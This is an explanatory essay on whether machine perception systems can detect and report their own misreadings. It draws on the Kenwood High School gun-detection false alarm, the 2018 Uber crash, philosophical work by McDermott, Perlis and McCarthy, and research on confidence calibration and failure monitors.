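# Whether and how AI systems can report their own perceptual misreadings

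## What is a perceptual misreading, and what would it mean to report one?

Machine perception is the part of AI that turns sensor data, such as a camera image, into descriptions of the world. It might identify a pedestrian at the kerb, a tumour in a scan, or the number on a licence plate. A perceptual misreading occurs when the system interprets part of its input as something other than what is there. Engineers usually discover misreadings by comparing the system's output with the right answer. To report its own misreading, a system would have to identify which part of the input it misread, what it took that part to be, and what was really there.

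### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. At 7:04 p.m., a gun-detection system made by Omnilert and connected to the school's cameras issued an alert for a possible firearm. Police officers arrived, pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. He told The Baltimore Banner that they found only the Doritos bag. Thirteen months later, Allen and three friends whom police had detained with him sued the school district, the police and Omnilert, as CBS News reported in *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*.

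People had corrected the mistake well before the police came. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), two school safety officials and a police facilitator reviewed the alert at 7:05 and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

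Most gun detectors, according to Omnilert, send one video frame with a box around the suspected weapon. The company's own product sends the full picture, an enlargement highlighting the suspected gunman, a video clip and the camera's location. The Kenwood alert also carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent, according to the students' legal complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The recipients therefore had a place in the image, a label and a number, but no account of the alert mentions a second candidate, such as a bag or a phone, or any sign of doubt other than a rating below 100 per cent.

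The correction came entirely from people. Omnilert's reviewers passed the alert on, and the district's three reviewers then recognised the crisps, according to the complaint as described on the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, which the students' lawyers maintain. The cancellation went out separately from the alert, as a text message, and Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that anyone who had zoomed in on the picture on a phone could overlook it, The Baltimore Banner reported. The complaint alleges that the principal forwarded a screenshot of the original alert. The screenshot showed the suspected gun but not the cancellation.

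People still disagree about which part of the scene the system misread. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The Inspector General's investigators concluded that the perceived threat was the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, and that the system had not identified the bag itself. The two explanations may be compatible. According to Omnilert, its software first finds a person, then searches near the body for a firearm, then follows the object over several frames to check whether it sits in the hand and moves as a gun would. A shiny packet and a suggestive grip could therefore both have contributed to the false detection. A system reporting this misreading would have to identify where the error lay, and an investigation with access to the footage did not settle that.

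The company and the district's superintendent both maintained that the system had worked as designed. A system can work as designed and still produce a misreading. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Designing a system this way means accepting many false alarms. The Inspector General reported that fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police.

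### How pixels become labels and sentences

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier assigns one label to the whole image. An object detector labels several things in it and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each. Omnilert and many other developers use convolutional neural networks for this work. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The first layer of filters responds to simple features such as edges. Later layers take the earlier results as input and respond to larger patterns, perhaps a barrel or a grip. The numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input are called activations. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over thousands of labelled examples until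 the network's outputs mostly match the labels.

At the end the network computes a raw score *z* for each class it can assign. A common last step, the softmax function, turns the raw scores into shares of one:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Suppose a network has three classes, gun, bag and phone, and computes raw scores of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5 for a patch of an image. Softmax converts these to about 90, 7 and 3 per cent. Without the class "bag", the same patch would have come out as a gun at 97 per cent, because softmax makes the percentages for the available classes add up to 100. (Many detectors score each class separately instead, but those scores can mislead too.) Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of ways to catch perception failures, point out that softmax only rescales numbers,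 was never meant to yield meaningful probabilities, and often gives overconfident ones. In the system behind the Kenwood alert, fewer than one alert in a hundred needed the police, so unless that alert's 90 per cent was far above the usual score, it cannot be the chance of a real threat.

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it has no fixed list of labels. In a common design, the model first cuts the image into small squares. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, for example, gives 576 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. An image encoder turns the squares into lists of numbers, and a connecting layer converts these into the format the language model uses for tokens, which are pieces of words. The converted squares are called image tokens. The language model processes the image tokens together with the tokens of the user's question,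 and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token. These lists are also activations. The model uses the last of them to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The image remains available throughout, but nothing in this loop checks the finished sentence against it, so fluent text can stop matching the image. An object hallucination is a misreading in which a model describes an object that is not in the image, such as a fork beside a plate where the photograph shows only tablecloth. It may be hard to find any region that the model mistook for a fork. The model may have written "fork" more because forks accompany plates in many texts than because of anything in the photograph.

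Researchers can look for signs of such errors in a network's activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from them. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, stores the activations from a chosen layer, and labels each case with the fact of interest, such as whether the picture contains a dog or whether the model's answer was wrong. The probe then learns to predict the label from the stored activations, while the network is left unchanged. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract, though the network may not use it.

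### Misreadings and other wrong answers

Only some wrong answers about images are misreadings. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) describe a clear misreading in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*. They showed a VLM a photograph of the Mukden Palace in Shenyang, China, and asked where the complex was. The model said Beijing. When asked whether the picture showed the Mukden Palace, it misidentified the building as the Forbidden City, even though the image was good enough.

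A model can also answer wrongly because it lacks a fact, even when it recognizes what is in the image. In another of their examples, the model said an insect was native to the East Coast of North America, though it accepted that the insect was a Pale Tussock Moth, a species native to Europe and Asia. A line from a field guide would help this model, but a sharper photograph would not.

A water droplet on the lens, a faulty sensor or heavy blur can leave too little evidence in an image to identify anything. The system should then report that the image is inconclusive, but systems often interpret it anyway and so misread it. Earlier work reviewed by Vo and colleagues found that VLMs rarely flagged degraded medical images as poor, even when the prompt invited them to, and then gave inaccurate diagnoses.

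A reasoning error comes later still. A model might correctly read a station clock as 9:50 and the departure board as 10:15, then get the subtraction wrong and answer that the train leaves in 35 minutes.

The borders between these cases are not sharp. Vo and colleagues separate failed recognition from missing knowledge by asking the model further questions, but they warn that the resulting labels describe how the model behaved under test and do not prove a single cause. A model might recognise a moth well enough to confirm its name and still represent it too coarsely to retrieve where it lives. A system may also encounter an object for which it has no category. Ferreira and colleagues describe a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes whose labels do not include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, every label the network can assign to it is wrong. At best, such a network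 might detect that something was off without being able to name the dog.

Kenwood belongs mainly with the misreadings, because the picture held enough evidence for a better reading. The district's reviewers recognised the crisps within two minutes, and, according to WMAR-2 News, officers at the scene looked at the alert picture together and concluded that it looked more like a bag. The company's remarks about lighting do suggest that the image was poor, and the company's own reviewers did not catch the mistake.

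### What a report can contain, and when it can come

Some reports of a misreading are much more informative than others. The table orders them roughly from least to most informative, with invented examples of what each might have looked like at Kenwood.

| Form of report | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence score | Gun, 55 per cent | Where the doubt lies and what else the object might be |
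| Warning flag | Gun; do not rely on this output | The place and nature of the fault |
| Map of doubtful regions | The alert picture with the area around the hand shaded | Any alternative interpretation |
| Error record | Region: object in the hand. Assigned: gun. Correct: crisp packet | How the mistake came about |
| Sentence | "I took the crisp packet in his hand for a gun, probably because of the glare on the foil." | Nothing, in principle |

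A flag is less detailed than a score but can be more informative. A score ranks interpretations of the scene, and a low one may mean only that the scene is ambiguous. A flag is a judgement about whether the output can be trusted. It can come from the perception network itself, if its designers trained it to reject doubtful inputs, or from a monitor, a separate component that makes this judgement. An error record, the representation with the three parts named at the outset, goes further because another program could use it to delete the gun, insert the packet and recall the alert.

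Sentences can express more than scores or flags, but they offer the weakest guarantee that they reflect an actual error. A VLM can generate "I may have made a mistake" about any picture, including one it read correctly. The sentence is informative only if it depends on the error, so that the model would have written something different had it read the picture correctly. The same condition applies to scores and flags, but it is easier to forget when the model gives a fluent explanation.

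The timing of a report also limits what it can contain. Some warnings come before the output. Some monitors inspect the raw image before the perception network processes it, and Vo and colleagues apply their probes after a VLM has processed the picture and the question but before it has generated a word of the answer. Such a warning can prevent harm because nobody has acted on the output yet, but it cannot name a mistaken label that the system has not yet produced. Doubt expressed during the output can draw on more evidence. A video detector may find that the object stops looking like a gun in the next few frames, or a VLM may give "gun" only a slightly higher probability than "bag" as it generates the word. An admission afterwards can describe the completed error in full, but by then the output may have spread, as it did at Kenwood, where two minutes were enough for the wrong picture to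 reach people who would miss the correction.

The officials who cancelled that alert did, in effect, what an error record requires when they looked at what the system had marked, rejected "gun" and recognised a bag of crisps. Can a machine produce such a report about its own perception? If it can, would the report be self-knowledge, or would it be more like the officials' verdict, a correct judgement about a perceptual system made from outside it?

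## What must a system represent in order to say that it misread something?

The officials at Kenwood High School could correct the gun alert because they had both the picture and the software's label. A machine that reports its own misreading has to compare the same two things, so it needs access to its own earlier output. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale University, used a thought experiment about a stick in a pool to work out what a robot can and cannot do without that access.

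### The stick in the pool

In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, chapter 3 of *Mind and Mechanism* (2001), McDermott imagines a robot that pushes a straight stick into water. Refraction makes the stick look kinked at the surface, so the robot's vision system outputs "bent". The robot then feels the stick, finds no kink, and decides that it never bent. McDermott did not expect any robot of the time to do this, because glints on the water would probably have disrupted its vision system, or the system would have detected two sticks. In the thought experiment, he improves the robot's typed reports step by step until one amounts to saying that the stick *appeared* bent.

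In the crudest version of McDermott's example, the robot types "stick bent" when the stick enters the water and "stick straight" after feeling it. Both lines describe the stick, and neither records a mistake. A robot that had watched a rubber rod bend and spring back would type the same thing. McDermott adds that this may do no harm. If the robot is exploring another planet and sending its findings home, people on Earth can work out that the stick was probably straight all along, even though the robot has not identified its error.

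A better robot types "Correction: stick never bent". It is now right about the stick's past as well as its present. Averaging sight and touch would give a slightly bent stick, so the robot needs a method that can discard the evidence of one sense altogether. But the correction is only about the stick, and after typing it the robot may keep no record of ever having concluded anything else.

McDermott therefore gives the robot a memory for its own reports. It can now say something like "I concluded bent and then I concluded straight, rejecting the earlier conclusion". Many people would accept that as an admission of error, but McDermott thinks something is still missing, because the robot cannot explain where the first conclusion came from. It has nothing that connects the conclusion with how the stick looked, so as far as it can tell, the cause might have been a slip in its reasoning or a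 garbled message.

The last step is to give the robot access to the output of its vision system, represented as the output of that system. The robot can then represent that its vision system reads the stick as bent and that the reading is false. "The stick appeared bent" is a shorter way to report this. An illusion can also persist after it is corrected, as when a person who understands refraction still sees the kink. A robot that only remembers its conclusions can withdraw a past one, but it needs access to its vision system to report that the stick still looks bent.

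### One output, two uses

McDermott distinguishes normal access to a module's output, in which the system treats the output as information about the world, from introspective access, in which it treats the output as information about the module. The same output, "stick bent," can be a reason to look for a straighter stick under normal access and a reason to distrust the vision system near water under introspective access.

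A perceptual system can correct a distortion without introspective access. The archer fish may be an example. It shoots droplets at insects to knock them into the water, so it has to look through the same boundary that fools the robot. McDermott supposes that evolution has built the correction into the fish's visual system. If so, the fish never receives a false reading and has none to report. Engineers do something similar when they remove a lens's distortion from an image before passing it to the recognition software. Such a system makes fewer errors, but it cannot detect when the built-in correction is wrong, for example because someone has changed the lens.

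People, by contrast, can access perceptual outputs that they do not believe. McDermott's explanation is that a false reading is useful evidence, because the next time the brain receives one of the same kind, it may be able to predict the truth immediately.

A system's design determines how much of its own processing it can inspect. A person looking through a stereoscope sees one scene in depth while knowing that there are really two flat pictures. The brain gets the depth by matching small patches of the two images and measuring how far each patch has shifted, but people have no access to this matching, only to the depth it produces. McDermott describes two other possible designs. In one, the viewer would be aware of the shifts and could decline to infer depth from them. In the other, the viewer would be aware only of the final conclusion that there are two flat pictures, and would have no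 impression of depth. McDermott suspects that a robot of this last kind might be easier to build than one like us. Such a robot could never report that the pictures had looked deep.

The same limit applies to any system that works in steps. Omnilert's software, for example, reaches its alerts in three stages. A component with access only to the final alert could report that "gun" was wrong, but not which stage had gone wrong. The company and the Inspector General disagreed about roughly that question.

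McDermott returned to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* (2007), a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consciousness*, this time using a chess-playing robot as the example. The robot's recogniser outputs that there is a pawn at position x, y, z. For the purpose of playing chess, this is a fact about the board. McDermott then adds a "perception tuner", a component that works on the recogniser itself. For the tuner, the same output is the fact that the recogniser has classified something as a pawn at x, y, z, whether or not a pawn is there. If no pawn is there, the tuner needs a datum that records three things: which part of the perceptual field the recogniser misinterpreted, how it interpreted that part, and how it should have interpreted it.

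The tuner is a more modest and practical example than the stick robot. It doesn't converse and may have no words at all. Ordinary training already uses these three items, since a training program compares the network's output for an image with the correct label. But people normally supply the labels, and the program need not keep a record of a particular mistake after adjusting the weights. The finished network then runs without access to any of this information. It would be new for a system to assemble the three items itself, about its own output, while running.

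### The error record

An error record stores McDermott's three-part datum. Suppose the chess robot's camera looks down on a board with squares five centimetres wide, and the recogniser mistakes a white bishop for a pawn. The record might read:

```
region:    camera image 318, pixels 412–447 across, 206–263 down
assigned:  "white pawn at x = 22.5, y = 17.5, z = 0"
correct:   white bishop at x = 22.5, y = 17.5, z = 0
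```

The region is a patch of the image, while the other two lines give places on the board, in centimetres from one corner. The square is e4 in chess notation. To fill in the region, the system has to treat the image itself as an object. McDermott notes that the vision systems of 2001 extracted information from their arrays of pixel values and then discarded the arrays. A robot that did this could report that it had been wrong about the piece on e4, but not which pixels it had misread. People also find this kind of access hard, and need training like an artist's to notice how little of the visual field a distant figure takes up.

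Without the region field, the robot can report only that it mistook a bishop for a pawn. There may be sixteen pawns on the board, so the program that chooses the moves cannot identify which entry to change, and the tuner has no image patch to work on. The robot could still count how often the recogniser confuses the two pieces.

Without a record of the interpretation it assigned, the robot can report that there is a bishop on e4 and that it somehow misread the piece, but not how the piece appeared. This is enough to choose the next move, but not to find earlier decisions that depended on the error. For example, playing Black, the robot may have put its queen on b7, where a pawn on e4 could not capture it but a bishop could if the squares between were empty. To know that the queen needs rescuing because of the misreading, the robot must know that it had counted on a pawn.

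A system that lacks the correct interpretation can still retract the wrong one by reporting that the thing on e4 is not a pawn. This is less useful to the tuner, which can make "pawn" less likely for that patch but has no correct label to make more likely. However, a retraction may be all that is needed to prevent harm. "Not a gun" would have been enough to keep the police away from Taki Allen, even if nobody had identified the crisps. Retractions are also often available sooner, because a system can often find out that a reading is wrong long before it can find the right one.

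The fields also need a way to record that nothing is there. If a model describes a fork on a bare tablecloth, the correct interpretation is that there is no fork. If a detector overlooks a pedestrian, the assigned interpretation is empty road. "Nothing is there" is a claim about the scene, while "I do not know what is there" is a gap in the system's knowledge, so storing both as a blank will mislead any program that uses the record. The region may also have to stay empty, since the model may have described the fork without any part of the image prompting it.

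A record may need more than three fields, depending on its use. If the scene can change, the record should also give the time that the disputed reading describes. A camera that reads a traffic light as red and, ten seconds later, as green has made no mistake, and a reader can't tell from the two lines typed by the crudest stick robot whether the stick changed in a similar way. Anyone who wants to undo the consequences of a misreading also needs to know when it was corrected. At Kenwood, the principal acted on a reading that the reviewers had already withdrawn. A tuner working through stored images doesn't need either time.

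The source of a correction matters to anyone who must decide whether to believe it. The stick robot relied on touch, so if its touch sensor later proves faulty, every correction based on touch becomes doubtful. The robot can find those corrections only if its records name their source. A tuner also needs to know the source, because if the "correct" labels came from the same recogniser on another occasion, training on them may reinforce its existing tendencies. A dispatcher deciding whether to recall a patrol car needs less detail, provided someone with authority has issued the correction.

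A suspected cause is what makes a record useful for new cases. "This stick looked bent" covers one stick, while "this stick looked bent because it stood in water" also covers oars and reeds. McDermott's reason for having introspective access at all, the ability to anticipate the next false reading, depends on some grouping of this kind. But a cause is a hypothesis, and it is the field most likely to be wrong. After months of investigation, people still gave different causes for the Kenwood alert. A sensible design would store the cause separately, so that a bad guess about it did not cast doubt on the correction. In a system with several modules, the record should also name the one that produced the reading. With these additions, the stick robot's record would be:

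```
region:              image 77, the stick, at and below the waterline
assigned:            "stick bent"
correct:             stick straight
module:              vision system
time of reading:     10:42:07
time of correction:  10:42:31
source:              touch
suspected cause:     refraction at the water surface
```

### A symbol for the symbol

Both records put the assigned interpretation in quotation marks. The system needs these marks, or some equivalent, to store the description without asserting it. After the correction, the chess robot should believe that there is no pawn on e4, yet its memory still contains the words "white pawn" with the coordinates of e4. A program that searched the memory for facts about the board could find those words and add the pawn back to the robot's model of the board.

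*An Error-Theory of Consciousness* (Perlis, 1994) builds a theory around this question. Don Perlis, a computer scientist, begins with the difference between a symbol and what it stands for. A person can change the thought "this is a dog" to "this is a wolf" at will, but cannot so easily change a dog into a wolf. A mind works only with representations, never with the dog itself, so to distinguish the dog from its own idea of the dog it needs two of them: a symbol for the dog and a symbol for that symbol. Written English uses quotation marks to refer to the symbol, so we write that a dog has four legs but that "dog" has three letters.

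In Perlis's account, correcting an error involves changing how the system uses a representation. At first the system simply uses the symbol, without distinguishing its belief from reality. Then something conflicts with the belief, as when a stick that looks bent feels straight. The system suspends the belief by quoting it, so that it now treats "the stick is bent" as a representation of its own that may or may not match the world. It can then build a new model of the world in which the stick is straight.

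Perlis does not think that this requires human language. A raccoon that climbs out of a lake and rubs the water from its eyes does not go on believing that the shore itself is blurry. Developmental psychologists study the same ability in children under the name "appearance-reality distinction". An example is understanding that a ball can look blue in a certain light but really be white. Perlis complained that AI research had made little use of this distinction.

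Storing a statement in quotation marks is not enough for a system to recognize an error as its own, since a robot might store "stick bent" that way because another robot transmitted it. Perlis therefore requires an agent to represent the thing, its own symbol for the thing, and the relation between the two and itself, along with some means of adjusting that relation. The agent has to locate the faulty symbol among its own beliefs, because those are what it can revise. He concludes that it needs a robust self-model, a representation of itself as something that holds beliefs, undergoes events and records them. In a later paper, *Consciousness as Self-Function* (1997), he goes further and argues for a special "strong" form of self-reference, which he identifies with consciousness.

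McDermott replies that self-models are commonplace and need no special self-reference. The stick chapter gives the example of a robot that stands beside a bomb with a lit fuse and simulates what will happen next. The simulation needs a symbol for the robot, which McDermott calls R, to predict that the robot will be destroyed unless it rolls away. R is like the other symbols, except that the program connects it with the robot's own knowledge and planned actions. The model cannot be complete, because a full model of the robot would have to contain the model itself. Even Perlis grants that a praying mantis does a good deal of self-modelling, because it attacks other mantises but not itself.

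McDermott's argument is stronger than Perlis's on what the error record needs. The perception tuner needs symbols for the recogniser, its outputs and whatever settings the tuner can change. It doesn't need the word "I", since an internal address for the recogniser would work just as well. Perlis is still right that the record must identify whose output was wrong, because otherwise nobody can repair the right component.

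The word "I" is a problem only when the system puts the error record into a sentence. Suppose one program supervises ten cameras and reports that camera four misread a licence plate. Whether the program should say "I misread it" depends on whether camera four is part of the system that is speaking. McDermott met the same problem when trying to separate what a robot's vision system can react to from what the robot can react to. He defined "the robot as a whole" as whatever we are talking to when we talk to the robot, a trick he called slightly dubious. Both authors also connect these structures with conscious experience, but the contents of an error record do not depend on whether they are right.

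John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, wanted robots to represent far more about themselves than a perception tuner does. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) defined an AI program as self-conscious if it has certain facts about its own thinking. The paper offers fragments of a logical language for stating such facts. In the abstract of a version revised up to 2002, McCarthy counts information as conscious if the system can observe it and so gain knowledge about it.

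*Todd Moody's Zombies* (McCarthy, 1997) lists some specific requirements for a robot. It should keep a journal of physical and intellectual events so that it can refer to its past beliefs, observations and actions. It should be able to observe how it arrived at a belief, and should keep a pedigree for each belief, a record of what it rests on, so that it can revise the belief if that basis changes. It should also be able to answer both "Why do I believe p?" and "Why don't I believe p?". The journal is the memory that the stick robot lacked at first, and the pedigree serves the same purpose as the source field in the error record.

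McCarthy also held that a program has such information only if it can use it in its reasoning. Some programs of the time, called reason maintenance systems, kept pedigrees for their beliefs, but not as sentences they could reason with. Likewise, a program that works through a stack of subgoals does not necessarily observe its goals; the stack has to be "observable and not merely obeyable". This is close to McDermott's distinction between normal and introspective access, extended from perception to goals and beliefs.

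McCarthy's list has no equivalent of the region field, because it covers beliefs in general and a belief need not come from any part of an image. The 1995 paper does allow for the correct interpretation being unknown. McCarthy expects a robot to conclude quite often that its memory cannot settle a question and that it must look for outside information.

### What the Uber test car discarded

A fatal crash in 2018 shows what can happen when a perception system does not keep its earlier readings. On 18 March, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

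The software predicted where an object would go by combining a goal with a tracking history, the series of places where the system had already detected the object. The goal came from the label. For example, the software normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the existing tracking history and started a new one. An object labelled "other", meaning unknown, had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. The table follows the NTSB's log. The first detection came from radar, and all later labels came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

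| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Tracking history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Unavailable |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Dropped |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | In use |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Standing still, or along the lane to the left | Dropped at each change |
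| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Dropped |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | In use |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path | Dropped |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Dropped |

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking by one second in emergencies because the company worried about false alarms. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

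To discover its own misreadings, a system needs a memory of its outputs and a way to link outputs about the same object. McDermott's story takes for granted that the robot can identify the stick it feels as the one it saw, so even the crudest stick robot produces "bent" and "straight" about a single stick. Uber's path-prediction software lost this link each time the label changed because, according to the NTSB, the system then perceived the pedestrian as a new object. If one object is labeled first a vehicle and then a bicycle, at least one label must be wrong, but there is no conflict if the system treats the bicycle as a new object.

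The car did store the labels, which is how investigators could list them later. Storing them was not enough to pass McCarthy's test, because the component that needed the history did not use it. The system also reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its fault alerts covered problems such as a sensor error or trouble with data recording, and they did not go off when the software misinterpreted data from a working sensor.

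After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes. At the investigators' request, the company also ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. But the new version included other changes, such as allowing for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions.

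Judging by the log, memory would probably not have been enough. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the system had a tracking history to use. Throughout that second, it kept predicting that the bicycle would follow the lane to the left, while the woman was walking across that lane. The NTSB cautions that the prediction depended on many factors, but a second of consistent tracking evidently did not outweigh the assumption that bicycles keep to their lanes. The NTSB gives three reasons for the failed prediction: the system never identified a pedestrian, it did not use tracking history across changes of label, and it could not assign anyone the goal of jaywalking.

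A usable memory could have supplied a partial error record. By 2.6 seconds before the impact, the record would have listed the tracked object as the region and "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" as the assigned interpretations, with the correct interpretation unknown. Even a full record would have been hard to write, because "bicycle" was partly right. The woman was pushing a bicycle, and the system's labels were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other, with none for a person on foot with a bicycle.

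The partial record would still have given the car a reason to slow down, since cars do not turn into bicycles. Instead, the software treated an object labeled "other" as stationary, although the label was supposed to mean that the system had not identified the object. But braking at every change of label would cause many false alarms for passengers and the drivers behind them, because an object's label can change when the object is merely far away or partly hidden.

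## Can a monitor tell when and where perception has failed?

The Uber car's fault alerts did not react to wrong labels. Engineers build monitors to detect such errors. Ferreira and colleagues sort these monitors by their place in the system. An internal monitor is part of the perception network, which its designers train to output a measure of trust with each answer. An external monitor is a separate component that takes in the network's input, activations or output. If it doesn't receive the label, it can't add the label to an error record.

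### The network's own confidence

The monitor that needs the least extra computation reuses a score the classifier already produces. The system accepts an answer if the top softmax score, the share that goes to the winning label, is above a threshold, and flags it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this on three standard collections of small images. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The result was 97 per cent for handwritten digits, 93 per cent for photographs in ten classes and 87 per cent for photographs in a hundred classes, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

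The score therefore sorts answers well, but its value is misleading. On the same three collections, wrong answers had average scores of 86, 80 and 66 per cent. When the researchers fed random noise to the digit classifier, it picked a digit with an average score of 91 per cent. Even good sorting leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. About 5 per cent of the ten-class answers were wrong, and only about 43 per cent of the flagged answers were errors, averaged over the range of thresholds.

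Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, examined whether users could take such scores at face value. They call a network calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, 80 are right. To measure the mismatch, they group answers with similar scores, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. This gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

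ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier gives 200 answers, 100 with a score of 0.9 and 100 with a score of 0.6. It gets 70 of the first group and 60 of the second right. The gap between score and accuracy is 0.2 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group contains half the answers, so the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1.

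Even a modest mismatch can make a monitor underestimate errors. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class image classifier's top scores averaged 98.1 per cent on 1,000 images, which implied about 19 errors. It made 76, for an accuracy of 92.4 per cent. On the test images, it most often mistook dogs for cats and cats for dogs.

However, a classifier can be well calibrated without its scores showing which answers are wrong. If it gives every answer a score of 0.8 and is right 80 per cent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers have the same score as its right ones.

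Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence to the way networks learn. The usual training loss for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising p. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from about 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the predicted label. Large networks can push p very close to 1 on their training images, and the inflated confidence carries over to new images, including those they get wrong. In one 110-layer network, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent during a stretch of training in which the loss on those images rose.

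Inputs unlike anything in the training set can produce high confidence scores for a different reason. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work that identifies ReLU and similar functions as a core reason for overconfidence far from the training data. In that region the network behaves like a linear function, so the gaps between its raw scores can keep growing with distance, and softmax converts a large gap into a probability near 1.

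A simple repair, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, which engineers choose using labelled images kept out of training. In the earlier example of a gun, a bag and a phone, dividing the raw scores by 2 lowers the share for "gun" from 90 to 68 per cent. The new figure may be more realistic, but "gun" still has the largest share. Scaling also largely preserves the order of a network's answers from most to least confident, so it does little to help a monitor tell right answers from wrong ones.

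*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that accuracy and calibration were improving together, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that this trend has since reversed and that the latest models tend to be underconfident. ConvNeXt, which labelled 86.2 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while a less accurate Vision Transformer, at 81.8 per cent, had an ECE of 0.038. Two accurate networks can therefore both report 90 per cent confidence and be right at different rates.

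Researchers have proposed many substitutes for the top score, but careful evaluations found that they rarely detect errors better, according to the review of earlier work in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026). For example, *ShiftGuard* combined confidence with a measure of how far an image's activations lay from familiar ones, and detected errors less well than with confidence alone. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) argue that this happens because most such distances measure how cleanly an image falls into one class, which the top score already reflects. Activations can also change in ways that don't affect the top score, so their detector removes the main directions of variation and checks whether what remains is typical of the assigned class. A dog with a cat's outline might get a high score for "cat" but leave a remainder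 that is unusual for cats.

A confidence score alone fills none of the three fields of an error record. But an object detector attaches each score to a box and a label, from which the system can copy the region and the assigned interpretation. With little extra computation, it can also use the runner-up label, "bag" in the example, as a guess at the correct interpretation. This doesn't work for an object that the detector overlooked, because that object has no box and therefore no score.

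### Predicting failure from the raw image

A separate model can also learn to predict failures from the camera image. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes one built for a drone that flew through dense forest near Carnegie Mellon University with a single forward-facing camera. The drone's perception system estimated depth by comparing successive frames. The planner then checked 78 possible five-metre flight paths for collisions.

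To create the training data, the team mounted a stereo camera next to the single one. They treated the stereo camera's map as the truth because it captures the scene from two viewpoints at once, which gives more dependable depth. For each image, they computed the share of flight paths that the drone's own system had correctly judged clear or blocked. The monitor learned to predict failure from the image and the motion between frames. The team collected 60,000 images in summer and winter, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They split the images by continuous stretches of flight because a random split would have put nearly identical frames in both sets.

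In flight, the monitor computed a score from 0 to 1 using only the camera feed. If the score rose above 0.5, the drone dropped its plan and shifted sideways, up or down for three seconds without turning, because sudden rotation could disrupt its vision. It resumed normal flight once the images looked reliable again. The monitor flagged overexposed frames and fast rotations, as well as open ground, which was not in its training data.

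Daftry and colleagues compared the monitor with a baseline, the perception system's own uncertainty, measured as the variance of its depth estimates averaged over the image. They ranked the test images by each signal, kept the ones ranked most reliable and measured the depth error on those. The images selected by the monitor had less error. They repeated the test with two other depth estimators, and for the less reliable one, the uncertainty signal did only slightly better than chance. On test flights at 1.5 metres per second, the drone covered more than 1,000 metres on average before its pilot had to step in, significantly farther than with an earlier controller that reacted directly to the camera image.

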